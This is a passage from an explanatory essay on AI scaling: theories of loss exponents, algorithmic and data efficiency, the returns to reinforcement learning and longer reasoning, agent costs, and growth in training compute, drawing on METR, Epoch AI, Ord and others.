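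The index is consistent with METR's exponential. If the best models gain 14 or 15 points in a year while their horizons double three times, each doubling corresponds to about five points, so a straight line on the index is an exponential in horizon length. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index can draw on many tests because it isn't tied to an outside unit such as human time, but this also makes it harder to interpret. A gain of five points doesn't have a fixed value in hours saved or jobs done.

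Epoch AI found that progress on several measures, including this index, sped up around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. It cautions that progress may not have sped up on work whose results are hard to check, because reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts during training, works best when a program can check the answer.

METR added some of that work to its tests in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design new tests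 for AI systems, but its staff found none of the designs useful.

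## Where the exponent comes from and whether research can change it

Under the refit of the 2022 law, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute, because the exponent for compute, κ, is only about 0.178. A training method with a larger exponent would need a smaller multiple of compute for each halving. Theorists have proposed several explanations for the exponent's size and disagree about whether better data or better networks could raise it.

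### Learning the commonest skills first

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives a power law from three assumptions. The first is that predicting text takes many separate skills and facts, each of which a model has either learned or not. The second is that models learn the most useful ones first. The third is that the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(a+1)), where a is a positive number that describes how quickly skills become rare.

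In the simplest version, each token depends on one skill, and a model that lacks it pays the same extra penalty whichever skill it is. The reducible loss after n skills is then proportional to the combined frequency of all the skills still to learn:

(n+1)^(−(a+1)) + (n+2)^(−(a+1)) + … ≈ n^(−a)/a

Suppose a is 0.5. Predicting text then requires the most common skill at 38% of tokens and the 100th at 0.04%. A model that has learned 100 skills lacks the required skill at 7.6% of tokens. With 400 skills, that share falls to 3.8%, and with 1,600, to 1.9%. Each quadrupling of skills halves the share, since 4^(−0.5) is one half. Returns diminish because the remaining skills come up so rarely that learning one more barely changes the average.

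If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model needs four times the parameters to learn four times the skills. The data has to grow faster, because a model must train on some minimum number of examples of a skill to learn it. The 400th skill is an eighth as common as the 100th, so going from 100 skills to 400 takes eight times as much text. Four times the parameters and eight times the text require 32 times the compute, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.2. In general, the exponent is *a* for parameters, *a*/(*a* + 1) for data and *a*/(*a* + 2) for compute.

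Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task made of 500 puzzles, whose frequencies followed a power law. To solve a puzzle, a network had to determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Small networks learned each puzzle suddenly, roughly from most to least common. Their average loss still fell smoothly as a power law, so a smooth loss curve can be the sum of many abrupt gains.

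The evidence from real language is weaker. In Pythia, a family of open language models, loss fell with model size with an exponent of 0.083, so skill frequencies should fall as k^(−1.083). To estimate those frequencies, the researchers grouped 10,000 tokens by how the smallest model would adjust its parameters to predict each one better. The group sizes fell roughly as k^(−1.24), with an uncertainty of at least 0.2 in the exponent. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, point out that the Pythia fit left out irreducible loss, and that including it nearly doubles the 0.083 exponent. The prediction would then be about k^(−1.16), which also agrees with the measurement, so the test is too imprecise to confirm much.

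The model also gets the balance between parameters and data wrong. From the refit's parameter exponent of 0.348, it predicts a data exponent of 0.258, but the refit has 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports the same tendency, with predictions that are good for parameters but usually too low for the training-step exponent. And in real language models, the loss on most tokens improves gradually over several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues can explain this by assuming that most tokens need many skills, but they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

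An older explanation, by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, relates the exponent to the dimension of the data. They treat training examples as points in a space and learning as filling the gaps between them. Halving the gaps takes twice as many points along a line, four times as many on a surface and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. If error shrinks as some power of the gap, it follows a power law in the number of examples, with an exponent inversely proportional to d. Data that vary in many independent ways would then have a small exponent. The explanation suits images better than text, because there is no obvious way to place sequences of discrete tokens in such a space.

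### The dispute over what fixes the exponent

Three papers from 2026 give different answers. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues calculate the data exponent from two properties of the text. One is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable with more preceding text. This gain shrinks as n^(−γ), where n is the number of preceding tokens. The other is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them, as n^(−β).

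A model can learn to use a distant token to predict the next one only if the correlation between them is larger than chance would produce. In a sample of D tokens, chance correlations have a size of about 1/√D, so the model can use roughly the last D^(1/(2β)) tokens. The remaining reducible loss comes from what it could have learned from earlier tokens, and therefore falls as D^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. The predicted exponent for a collection of Wikipedia articles was 0.141. Both predictions matched the learning curves of small transformers. At these exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 42 times as much data for TinyStories and about 136 times as much for Wikipedia.

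Cagnetta and colleagues had to train models to estimate γ, so their prediction isn't entirely independent of the networks, though several designs gave consistent values. Their experiments also covered effective contexts of only a few tens of tokens, while the latest models can take in over 100,000. If the theory holds at that scale, a developer who trains on the same text can't raise the exponent by adjusting a transformer. A different architecture might raise it, because convolutional networks have learned toy hierarchical languages faster than the theory allows.

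Barkeshli and colleagues showed that loss can follow a power law even when the training data has no power-law statistics. They connected 8,192 points with about 50,000 random links and generated sequences by walking randomly along the links. Nothing in these sequences follows a power law, and their correlations fade exponentially. Yet when a two-layer transformer learned to predict the next point, a power law fitted the fall in its loss much better than an exponential curve did. The average exponents were 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data.

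Ordinary statistics partly explains this. The reducible loss of a program that only counted which point follows which would fall as 1/D, because its estimates would become more accurate with more examples. Power laws can therefore come from averaging over more examples as well as from a long tail of rare skills.

The exponent still depended on the data. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on text of increasing realism, beginning with sequences in which each token depended only on the one before. The parameter exponent was 0.98 for those sequences, 0.55 for text from a one-layer language model and about 0.50 for text from a two-layer model. The data exponent stayed near 0.5 throughout. On real text, the parameter exponent was about 0.35 with standard settings and 0.5 with a different method of setting initial values and learning rates as a network gets wider. This difference hints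 that training methods can change an exponent, but the two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore defend nearly the opposite view in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They argue that the exponents come from general features of transformers and that the data affect only the coefficients:

L = E + c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ

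Here τ measures training time, m is the network's width and ℓ is its number of layers. The first exponent, 1/3, comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. As predictions become confident, softmax makes the training signal shrink as a power law. The width term arises because a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with each other. The depth term arises because layers do similar work and average out each other's errors.

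The number of parameters grows as m²ℓ, so in a well-shaped network the last two terms fall together as N^(−1/3). If training time is proportional to data, the best split of a compute budget then gives an exponent of 1/6. Halving the reducible loss would take 64 times the compute, for any text and any ordinary transformer. Liu and Gore expect mixture-of-experts models and several other new designs to change only the coefficients. That would still be useful, because with an exponent of 1/6, a 10% smaller coefficient reduces the loss as much as using 1.9 times the compute.

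This is a hypothesis in a position paper, though its formula fits three families of models reasonably well. The experiments with simplified text appear to contradict it, since the parameter exponent changed with the data. Liu and Gore could reply that their mechanism applies only when a model's predictions are sharply peaked, and predictions for random walks and simplified text are less so. They suggest that the low exponents derived from language statistics might describe early training, before the 1/3 law begins to hold. In their 2026 review, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn still treat the structure of the data as a leading explanation. They warn that exponents can depend on how developers prepare the data, and that the power law itself may partly reflect the formulas researchers choose to fit.

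The Chinchilla measurements can't settle the matter. The refit gives a compute exponent of 0.178, Liu and Gore's theory gives 0.167, and Barkeshli and colleagues get 0.16 by fitting a flexible curve to the same data. With these exponents, a halving takes 49, 64 and 76 times the compute, respectively.

### A better constant or a better exponent

Research could improve either the constant in front of C^(−κ) or κ itself. A threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency improves the constant and has the same effect as tripling compute at every scale. With κ at 0.178, this cuts the reducible loss by 18% once, but each further halving still takes 49 times the compute. Raising κ to 0.20 would lower that multiple to 32.

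The table gives the compute needed for each successive halving, as a multiple of what the existing method uses today. It assumes that the method with the larger exponent does no better than the existing one at today's scale.

| Halvings of the reducible loss | κ = 0.178 | κ = 0.178, with a threefold efficiency gain | κ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 16 | 32 |
| 2 | 2,400 | 790 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 116,000 | 39,000 | 33,000 |
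| 4 | 5.7 million | 1.9 million | 1.0 million |

The threefold efficiency gain is worth more for the first two halvings, after which the larger exponent is worth more. A developer planning only the next model might reasonably prefer the efficiency gain. The larger exponent would also be hard to recognise, because estimates of the current exponent already differ by about as much as 0.178 differs from 0.20.

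Comparing two methods at several scales would be more informative than fitting an exponent to each. If only the constant has improved, the new method's advantage is the same at every scale. If κ has risen from 0.178 to 0.20, the advantage grows by about 28% with each tenfold increase in the compute the old method uses.

### How fast training methods improve

In his Forethought essay, Ord cites a threefold annual gain, which he takes to improve only the constant. That rate agrees with a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of past language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year.

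Other estimates look similar but measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, quotes Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year and a price study's estimate of about threefold. The study removed the effect of cheaper hardware and looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition. The post argues that the study measures the efficiency of running models, and that most of this gain comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. Distillation makes an existing level of ability cheaper, but doesn't help a developer reach a level no model has reached.

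According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the assumptions behind these estimates could change them by close to a factor of ten. Even modest differences in the annual rate compound quickly. After five years, a 2.1-fold annual gain becomes 41-fold, and a fourfold annual gain becomes more than 1,000-fold.

### Gains that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from algorithmic progress over about a decade. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace that progress to particular inventions. They took a small modern transformer, removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains suggested an advantage of 21.7 times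 over an LSTM, the leading design for language before the transformer. When the improvements were tested together, the measured advantage was 7.9 times, because their effects partly overlapped.

The researchers then compared the designs at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats. The transformer's exponent for compute was 0.093, so these gaps imply an exponent of about 0.067 for the LSTM. But a modern transformer had almost the same exponent as one without the main improvements made since 2017.

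Ord's claim therefore seems right for most of the improvements Gundlach and colleagues tested, but not for the switch to transformers, which was by far the largest. A 2021 study of speech models also found that transformers scaled better than LSTMs.

Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the 2020 advice on dividing a compute budget also became more valuable with scale. A developer who followed the old advice would increase data only as C^0.26. Under the refit, the data term would then fall only as C^(−0.095) and eventually dominate the loss. Dividing the budget properly restores the exponent of 0.178, but a developer can make this correction only once.

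Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to transformers was worth 352 times the compute and the better division of budgets another 3.7 times. They estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, and those two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, which is less than computer hardware improved over the same decade.

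The extrapolation is long, since the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and the 2023 estimate is for 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the result a lot, and better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better. The experiments are good evidence that the gap widens with scale, but much weaker evidence that the gain is exactly 352 times. They also leave out reinforcement learning and other changes since 2023.

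If the result is roughly right, the annual rate of algorithmic progress partly reflects growth in compute. If developers stopped inventing anything and just kept building larger transformers, the models' efficiency would still rise by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but it wouldn't rise at all relative to an ordinary transformer. Ord multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress by the rate of growth in compute to estimate growth in effective compute, so he treats the two as more independent than they may be.

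A method with a better exponent can look unimpressive in a small experiment, or even worse than the existing method. Researchers without much compute might discard it before they reach the scale where its advantage becomes clear.

### Choosing better data

Developers can also try to improve the exponent by choosing which examples to train on. Sorscher and colleagues began with a simple classifier that separates two groups of points. As training goes on, random examples become less informative because most lie far from the boundary and the classifier already gets them right, so error falls as 1/D. In their theory, keeping only the hardest examples, which lie closest to the boundary, can make error fall exponentially with the number kept.

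That works only if the developer becomes more selective as the data grow. If the developer always keeps the same share, such as the hardest tenth, error falls exponentially at first but then returns to the same power law. When the starting dataset is small, keeping the hardest examples does worse than choosing at random, because the classifier hasn't learned the basics yet.

Sorscher and colleagues found better-than-power-law scaling in image classifiers, including some trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But most of the ten methods they compared for ranking images by difficulty worked poorly on ImageNet. The best method needed a lot of computation and a label for every image, though they developed another that worked nearly as well with less computation and no labels.

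A 2023 reply, *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, argues that methods which score each example are generally unsuitable when a developer keeps 30% of the data or less. In its experiments, performance dropped sharply in that range. Exponential scaling requires keeping an ever smaller share of the data, so it eventually requires pruning in the range where these methods fail.

The exponential curve also counts only the examples the developer keeps, but someone has to collect and rank a pool that grows faster than the training set. The skills model gives a rough idea of how much selection could save. If a is 0.5, a developer who could select the same number of examples of each skill would, to halve the loss, need four times the training data instead of eight, and 16 times the compute instead of 32. But the pool would still have to grow eightfold to contain enough examples of the rarest skills.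 The loss would also still follow a power law, because those skills would rarely be useful.

Better data have clearly helped language models, though perhaps only by improving the constant. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared improvements in models since GPT-2 with improvements in training text. The older text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit. Newer collections draw on the whole web, and some use a trained classifier to select text likely to improve a model. Better data accounted for most of the gain, but Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less.

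The size of the gain from better data is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web collections differed in efficiency by at most a factor of three, while the creators of one newer collection claimed a tenfold gain. If such a gain is the same at every scale, tenfold better data would give a one-time cut of about a third in the reducible loss.

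## Whether reinforcement learning and longer reasoning scale any better

Since 2024, developers have used growing amounts of compute for reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning, in addition to pre-training. RL rewards a pre-trained model's successful attempts at problems, which adds to the compute used in training. Letting the finished model reason for longer before it answers adds to the compute used for every answer. Both methods have produced large gains, but those gains may have taken little extra compute only because developers started from small amounts.

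### What the o1 charts imply about cost

In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1's accuracy on AIME rises with the logarithm of both the compute used for RL and the compute used to answer, though the two charts showing this have no numbers on their compute axes.

However, the slope for RL is about half the slope for inference, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord worked from the spacing of the axes, which cover roughly a hundredfold range. According to Epoch AI's reply to him, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), he found that 100 times the inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

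| Gain in accuracy | Multiple of inference compute | Multiple of RL compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 30 points | 10 | 100 |
| 60 points | 100 | 10,000 |

Ord found this broadly consistent with o3's training curve and with the differences between o1, o3 and GPT-5. But Epoch AI finds it hard to draw strong conclusions from a few points on charts without numbers, especially because small details of a training method can change the slopes.

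A straight line of this kind doesn't show that a model is reasoning well. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord points out that researchers got similar lines by running a model up to thousands of times on each problem and keeping the best answer. He guesses that o1 does better than this brute-force method, but says the charts provide little evidence of it.

OpenAI also reported that o1 scored 74% on AIME with one answer per problem. A majority vote among 64 answers raised that to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. These gains improved the odds of a correct answer 1.7-fold and 4.7-fold, respectively. Longer reasoning improved the odds 16-fold, from 20% to 80%, with only 100 times the compute. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of repeated answers, because o1 was already reasoning at its maximum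 setting in those tests and had already made the easier gains.

The benefit of extra inference also depends on the task. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a vote among 64 answers raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%. In a programming olympiad, a version of o1 scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem and 362 with 10,000, enough for a gold medal. Extra attempts help more in programming because programs can be tested.

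### How much of the gain came from longer answers

Ord concludes that RL scales much worse than both pre-training and inference. One of his reasons is that, by his estimate, a model gets 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training in RL than in pre-training. Pre-training corrects the model at every token. In RL, a model may write 10,000 tokens of working on a mathematics problem and then learn only whether its final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. That bit may be more useful than a bit about the next token in someone else's text, so the ratio doesn't translate directly into a difference in ability.

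Test scores don't show whether RL scales better than pre-training either. On the o1 chart, ten times the RL compute roughly doubled the odds of a right answer. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times the training compute multiplied the odds by 2.2 on MMLU-Pro. These figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different tests, and scores rise more steeply on a test whose questions are all about equally hard.

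RL also changes how much a model writes. To separate the direct effect of RL from the effect of longer answers, Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the model he assumed it was built on, the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5. He plotted accuracy against the number of tokens in the answer and drew a trend line through the results for Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 3.5 fell slightly below the line. Ord counted this gap at equal answer length as the direct effect of RL and attributed the rest of the improvement to answers up to 30 times as long.

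| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Using the same data, Anson Ho and Arden Berg at Epoch AI had credited about half of the improvement to each source. They measured the direct effect by turning off Sonnet 3.7's reasoning mode, but the model still wrote about twice as much as its predecessor, a difference that Ord's method corrects for.

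The split between RL and longer answers depends partly on how one attributes the gain. The older model couldn't have made good use of 30 times as many tokens without RL, so the larger gain required both RL and the extra tokens. Ord's method is most useful for working out who pays, because a developer pays for RL once, while longer answers add a cost every time the model runs. Epoch AI agrees that RL helps largely by making longer outputs productive, but adds that RL lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference.

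Ord studied one pair of models, and outsiders can't easily repeat Ord's analysis on later ones because each new release also includes improvements unrelated to RL. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on real work, but a finished model's score can't show how much RL contributed. The best evidence on RL comes from smaller models that researchers trained themselves.

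### A curve with a ceiling

The largest public study is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour), mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 problems and measured how often the model solved them as training went on. A power law fitted the results poorly, so they used an S-curve:

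R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after the model has used RL compute C. It starts at R₀ and can't rise above the ceiling R_max. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and b sets how steeply the curve rises.

In the researchers' longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, the success rate levelled off near 65%. An S-curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, while a power law fitted to the same points predicted a ceiling of 100%. When they left out more of the early points, the power law's ceiling fell to 74% and the S-curve's stayed at 64.5%.

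The two formulas are more closely related than this contrast suggests. When C is much larger than C_mid, the S-curve's remaining distance from the ceiling is approximately

R_max − R ≈ (R_max − R₀) × (C_mid/C)^b

This is a power law with a limit, like the loss laws with a floor, but its exponent, b, is much larger. For the best recipe at 16,000 GPU-hours, b was about 2, so near the ceiling each doubling of compute removes about three-quarters of the remaining gap. In the refit of the 2022 loss law, a doubling removes 12% of the reducible loss. In these RL experiments, performance rose quickly and then had little room left to improve.

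A forecaster who sees only the middle of an S-curve could easily mistake it for a straight line. The table uses invented values, with a start of 30%, a ceiling of 65% and b equal to 2. The straight line matches the S-curve's slope at the curve's midpoint.

| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Success rate on the S-curve | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 35% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
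| 2 | 58% | 60% |
| 4 | 63% | 72% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 84% |
| 16 | 64.9% | 96% |

The forecasts differ by at most two points in the first three rows, but by 31 points three doublings later. Near a ceiling, no practical multiple of compute will produce another equal gain, so the developer has to change something else.

Khatri and colleagues found several changes that raised the ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and beat the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much RL compute. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a better final result, as did updating the model on larger batches of problems. With one early recipe, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Many other popular changes mainly affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling. A method that looks better in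 a short run may therefore be worse in a long one, and a forecast based on one recipe can become outdated when developers adopt another.

The ceiling applies to one model, one recipe and one collection of about 53,000 problems, which the model trained on repeatedly. It doesn't show that RL in general has a limit at 65%, or that RL on new kinds of problem would stop helping. Epoch AI also uses the study to question Ord's figure of 10,000, because the best recipe's slope was more than twice that of an older method. If a better recipe doubled the slope on the o1 chart, a 60-point gain would take 100 times the RL compute. The experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they only show that such an improvement is plausible.

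Newer results don't settle whether gains from RL follow an S-curve or a logarithmic line. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model in two ways, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and code. They fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps, and the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When they continued training to step 350, almost doubling the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the line, while the mixed run levelled off and followed the S-curve more closely on several tests and on average. Predictions for coding and planning were less reliable than those for mathematics. They also note that Meta reported logarithmic gains from RL for its Muse Spark model in April 2026. Those were scores from training, and gains that look logarithmic over a limited range could still level off with more compute.

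Their other experiments suggest why a ceiling might exist. After RL on mathematics, the average number of distinct strategies the model used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On most of the mathematics tests, it solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. If RL mainly makes a model choose its best existing strategies more often, the gains should shrink as the model comes to choose them reliably. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. RL can therefore make very rare successes common enough to matter, so the starting model's usual performance isn't a good guide to the ceiling.

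### Why the first gains were cheap

When RL uses little compute compared with pre-training, a developer can multiply RL compute many times over before total training compute changes much. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pre-training. The table shows how total compute grows as RL compute increases from that level and pre-training compute stays the same.

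| RL compute, as a multiple of the start | Total training compute, with pre-training as 1 | Total, as a multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | |
| 10 | 1.38 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.75 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 38.5 | 8.1 |

With logarithmic returns, each row brings the same gain, about 15 points if the slope of the o1 chart applies. The first gain raises the cost of training by one third, while the third gain multiplies it by eight. The cost rises faster because RL grows from a small part of the total to almost all of it, while the returns to RL follow the same curve throughout.

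OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and announced o3's results only months after o1's. But once RL makes up most of the training budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. A forecaster who extrapolates from the pace between o1 and o3 assumes that RL can keep taking a larger share of the budget after it already has most of it.

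Whether RL or longer answers are the cheaper way to improve a model depends on how far RL has already been scaled. On Ord's slopes, increasing RL compute tenfold helps about as much as increasing inference compute 3.2 times. Suppose a developer spends equal amounts on training and on running its models. From DeepSeek's starting point, the first tenfold increase in RL adds 33% to the training bill, while getting the same gain from longer answers would add about 216% to the bill for running models, so RL is much cheaper. The second tenfold increase adds 245% to the training bill, which makes longer answers slightly cheaper. RL would stay cheaper for longer at a company that spends more on running its models than on training them, as Ord says major companies were already starting to do.

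Longer reasoning also started from a small base. If a model's answers cost a fraction of a cent, few customers will object to paying 30 times as much, but another 30-fold increase makes them 900 times as expensive. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the most expensive setting of OpenAI's o3 used over 1,000 times as much inference compute as o1's cheapest, and initially seemed to cost about $3,000 per puzzle. Ord notes that an untrained person could solve one for about $3. In a later thread, Ord (2025) reported that the estimate for o3's cheaper setting had risen from $20 to $200, and presumed that the expensive setting had cost about $30,000.

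Ord doesn't expect developers to rely on RL and longer answers alone. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he suggests that they found capabilities where scaling still took little compute, and that once they reach the best mix of the three kinds of compute, they will expand all three together. Further gains would then depend on total compute growing, as they did before 2024.

### What an hour of an agent's work costs

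METR's time horizons measure how long a task an agent can complete, but not the cost of the attempt. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord estimated an hourly rate from a METR chart of time horizon against cost. He divided the cost of a task at an agent's 50% horizon by the time a person would need to do it. If an agent's attempt at a task that takes a person two hours costs $20, its rate is $10 an hour, however quickly the agent finishes.

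Each agent has a spending level at which this rate is lowest, which Ord calls its sweet spot. Beyond it, the horizon grows more slowly than the cost, and eventually it hardly grows at all. Sweet spots ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. Agents could cost much more per hour near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time.

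Across the models on the chart, those with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly rates. If that continued, each new record would include more work that an agent could do but nobody would pay it to do. Ord called this moderate evidence in December 2025 and listed several weaknesses, including the small number of models and the chance that METR may have only estimated the cost figures for OpenAI's models. In the discussion thread, he called it "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

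Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached the opposite conclusion. It compared the cost of using agents and people for the same tasks, and found that the ratio at each model's 50% horizon hadn't risen from one model to the next. Among the tasks that agents completed, longer ones weren't more expensive relative to human labour than shorter ones. When it limited spending to 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon still doubled about every three months. At Ord's rate for an engineer, that limit is $3.75 for a task that takes a person an hour. This is a more direct test than Ord's because it measures what agents could have done under a fixed spending limit. The result suggests that rising costs probably don't explain most of the growth in time horizons.

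Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "more compute per task". Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more on the same task from taking on larger tasks. If agents do tasks eight times as long for eight times the cost, each task costs more but the hourly rate stays the same. Of the two, only spending more on the same task makes agents less competitive with people.

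### Why prices are both falling and rising

Epoch AI's main reply to Ord is that the high cost of a new ability doesn't last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score. Each token cost more, which reduced the saving to about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI puts the general trend very roughly at five- to tenfold a year, and attributes it to distillation, more concise reasoning, and better chips and software. At tenfold a year, a job that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

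Epoch AI acknowledges that the trend may look better on tests than in real work. Distilled models do especially well on benchmarks but tend to be brittle elsewhere. Models below a certain size may also be unable to handle long, varied tasks, however well developers train them.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT (2025) measured both price trends in *The Price of Progress*, using current and past prices for running benchmarks. The price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. But much of the progress at the frontier required more expensive models, and the price of running benchmarks on the best models available at the time rose three- to eighteenfold a year.

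Both can be true at once. The table assumes that running a benchmark with the best model costs $100 in the first year, and uses the slowest rate from each range.

| Level of ability | Price in year 0 | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of year 0 | $100 | $20 | $4 |
| Best of year 1 | Not available | $300 | $60 |
| Best of year 2 | Not available | Not available | $900 |

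Prices fall along every row, as Epoch AI says, while the price of the newest model triples each year. Someone with a fixed budget of $100 can afford the best model of year 0 immediately, but must wait about 8 months after release for the best of year 1 and about 16 months for the best of year 2. Because the delay grows with each new model, ability at a fixed budget improves about 60% as fast as the ability of the best models. With other combinations of the measured rates, the figure ranges from about 36% to 68%.

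Ord's prediction that practical use will fall further behind the records is therefore compatible with the falling prices Epoch AI reports. Redwood Research's results suggest that the delay is much shorter for METR's software tasks, where spending limits barely slowed progress. Epoch AI has also described how the two price trends could separate customers if demand for computing power outruns supply, with those who need the best models paying more and everyday users moving to smaller models that soon match today's best.

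## How far compute, power, data and money can still grow

Developers have sustained progress under the power law by multiplying compute. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even at fourfold growth a year, a run ten years later would be a million times larger. Shortages of electricity and money will probably slow that growth within a few years, long before the laws of physics do.

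### What the growth consists of

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the length of the run. Epoch AI measured all three for the largest models since 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | Factories, electricity and budgets |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times | The cost of delaying a release |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times | Engineering and, much later, physics |

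These rates multiply to 3.6, below the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly, because some models lack some of the figures.

Spending pays for more chips and longer runs, so it isn't a fourth factor. Together, these grew about 2.6-fold a year, so the cost of a run should have grown about as fast if the hourly price of a chip stayed the same. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that this cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, a trend that would take the largest runs past $1 billion by 2027.

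Chip speed can keep compounding as long as engineers keep improving chip designs. The number of chips can compound only while factories, power supplies and budgets also compound. The length of a training run can't compound for long, because developers eventually have to release the model.

Growth in the supply of chips has slowed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That average includes a surge in 2023, when the capacity sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. Since 2024 it has grown 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Compute spending is rising faster at the leading developers, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI according to estimates in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so both companies are probably taking a growing share of the world's chips.

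### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

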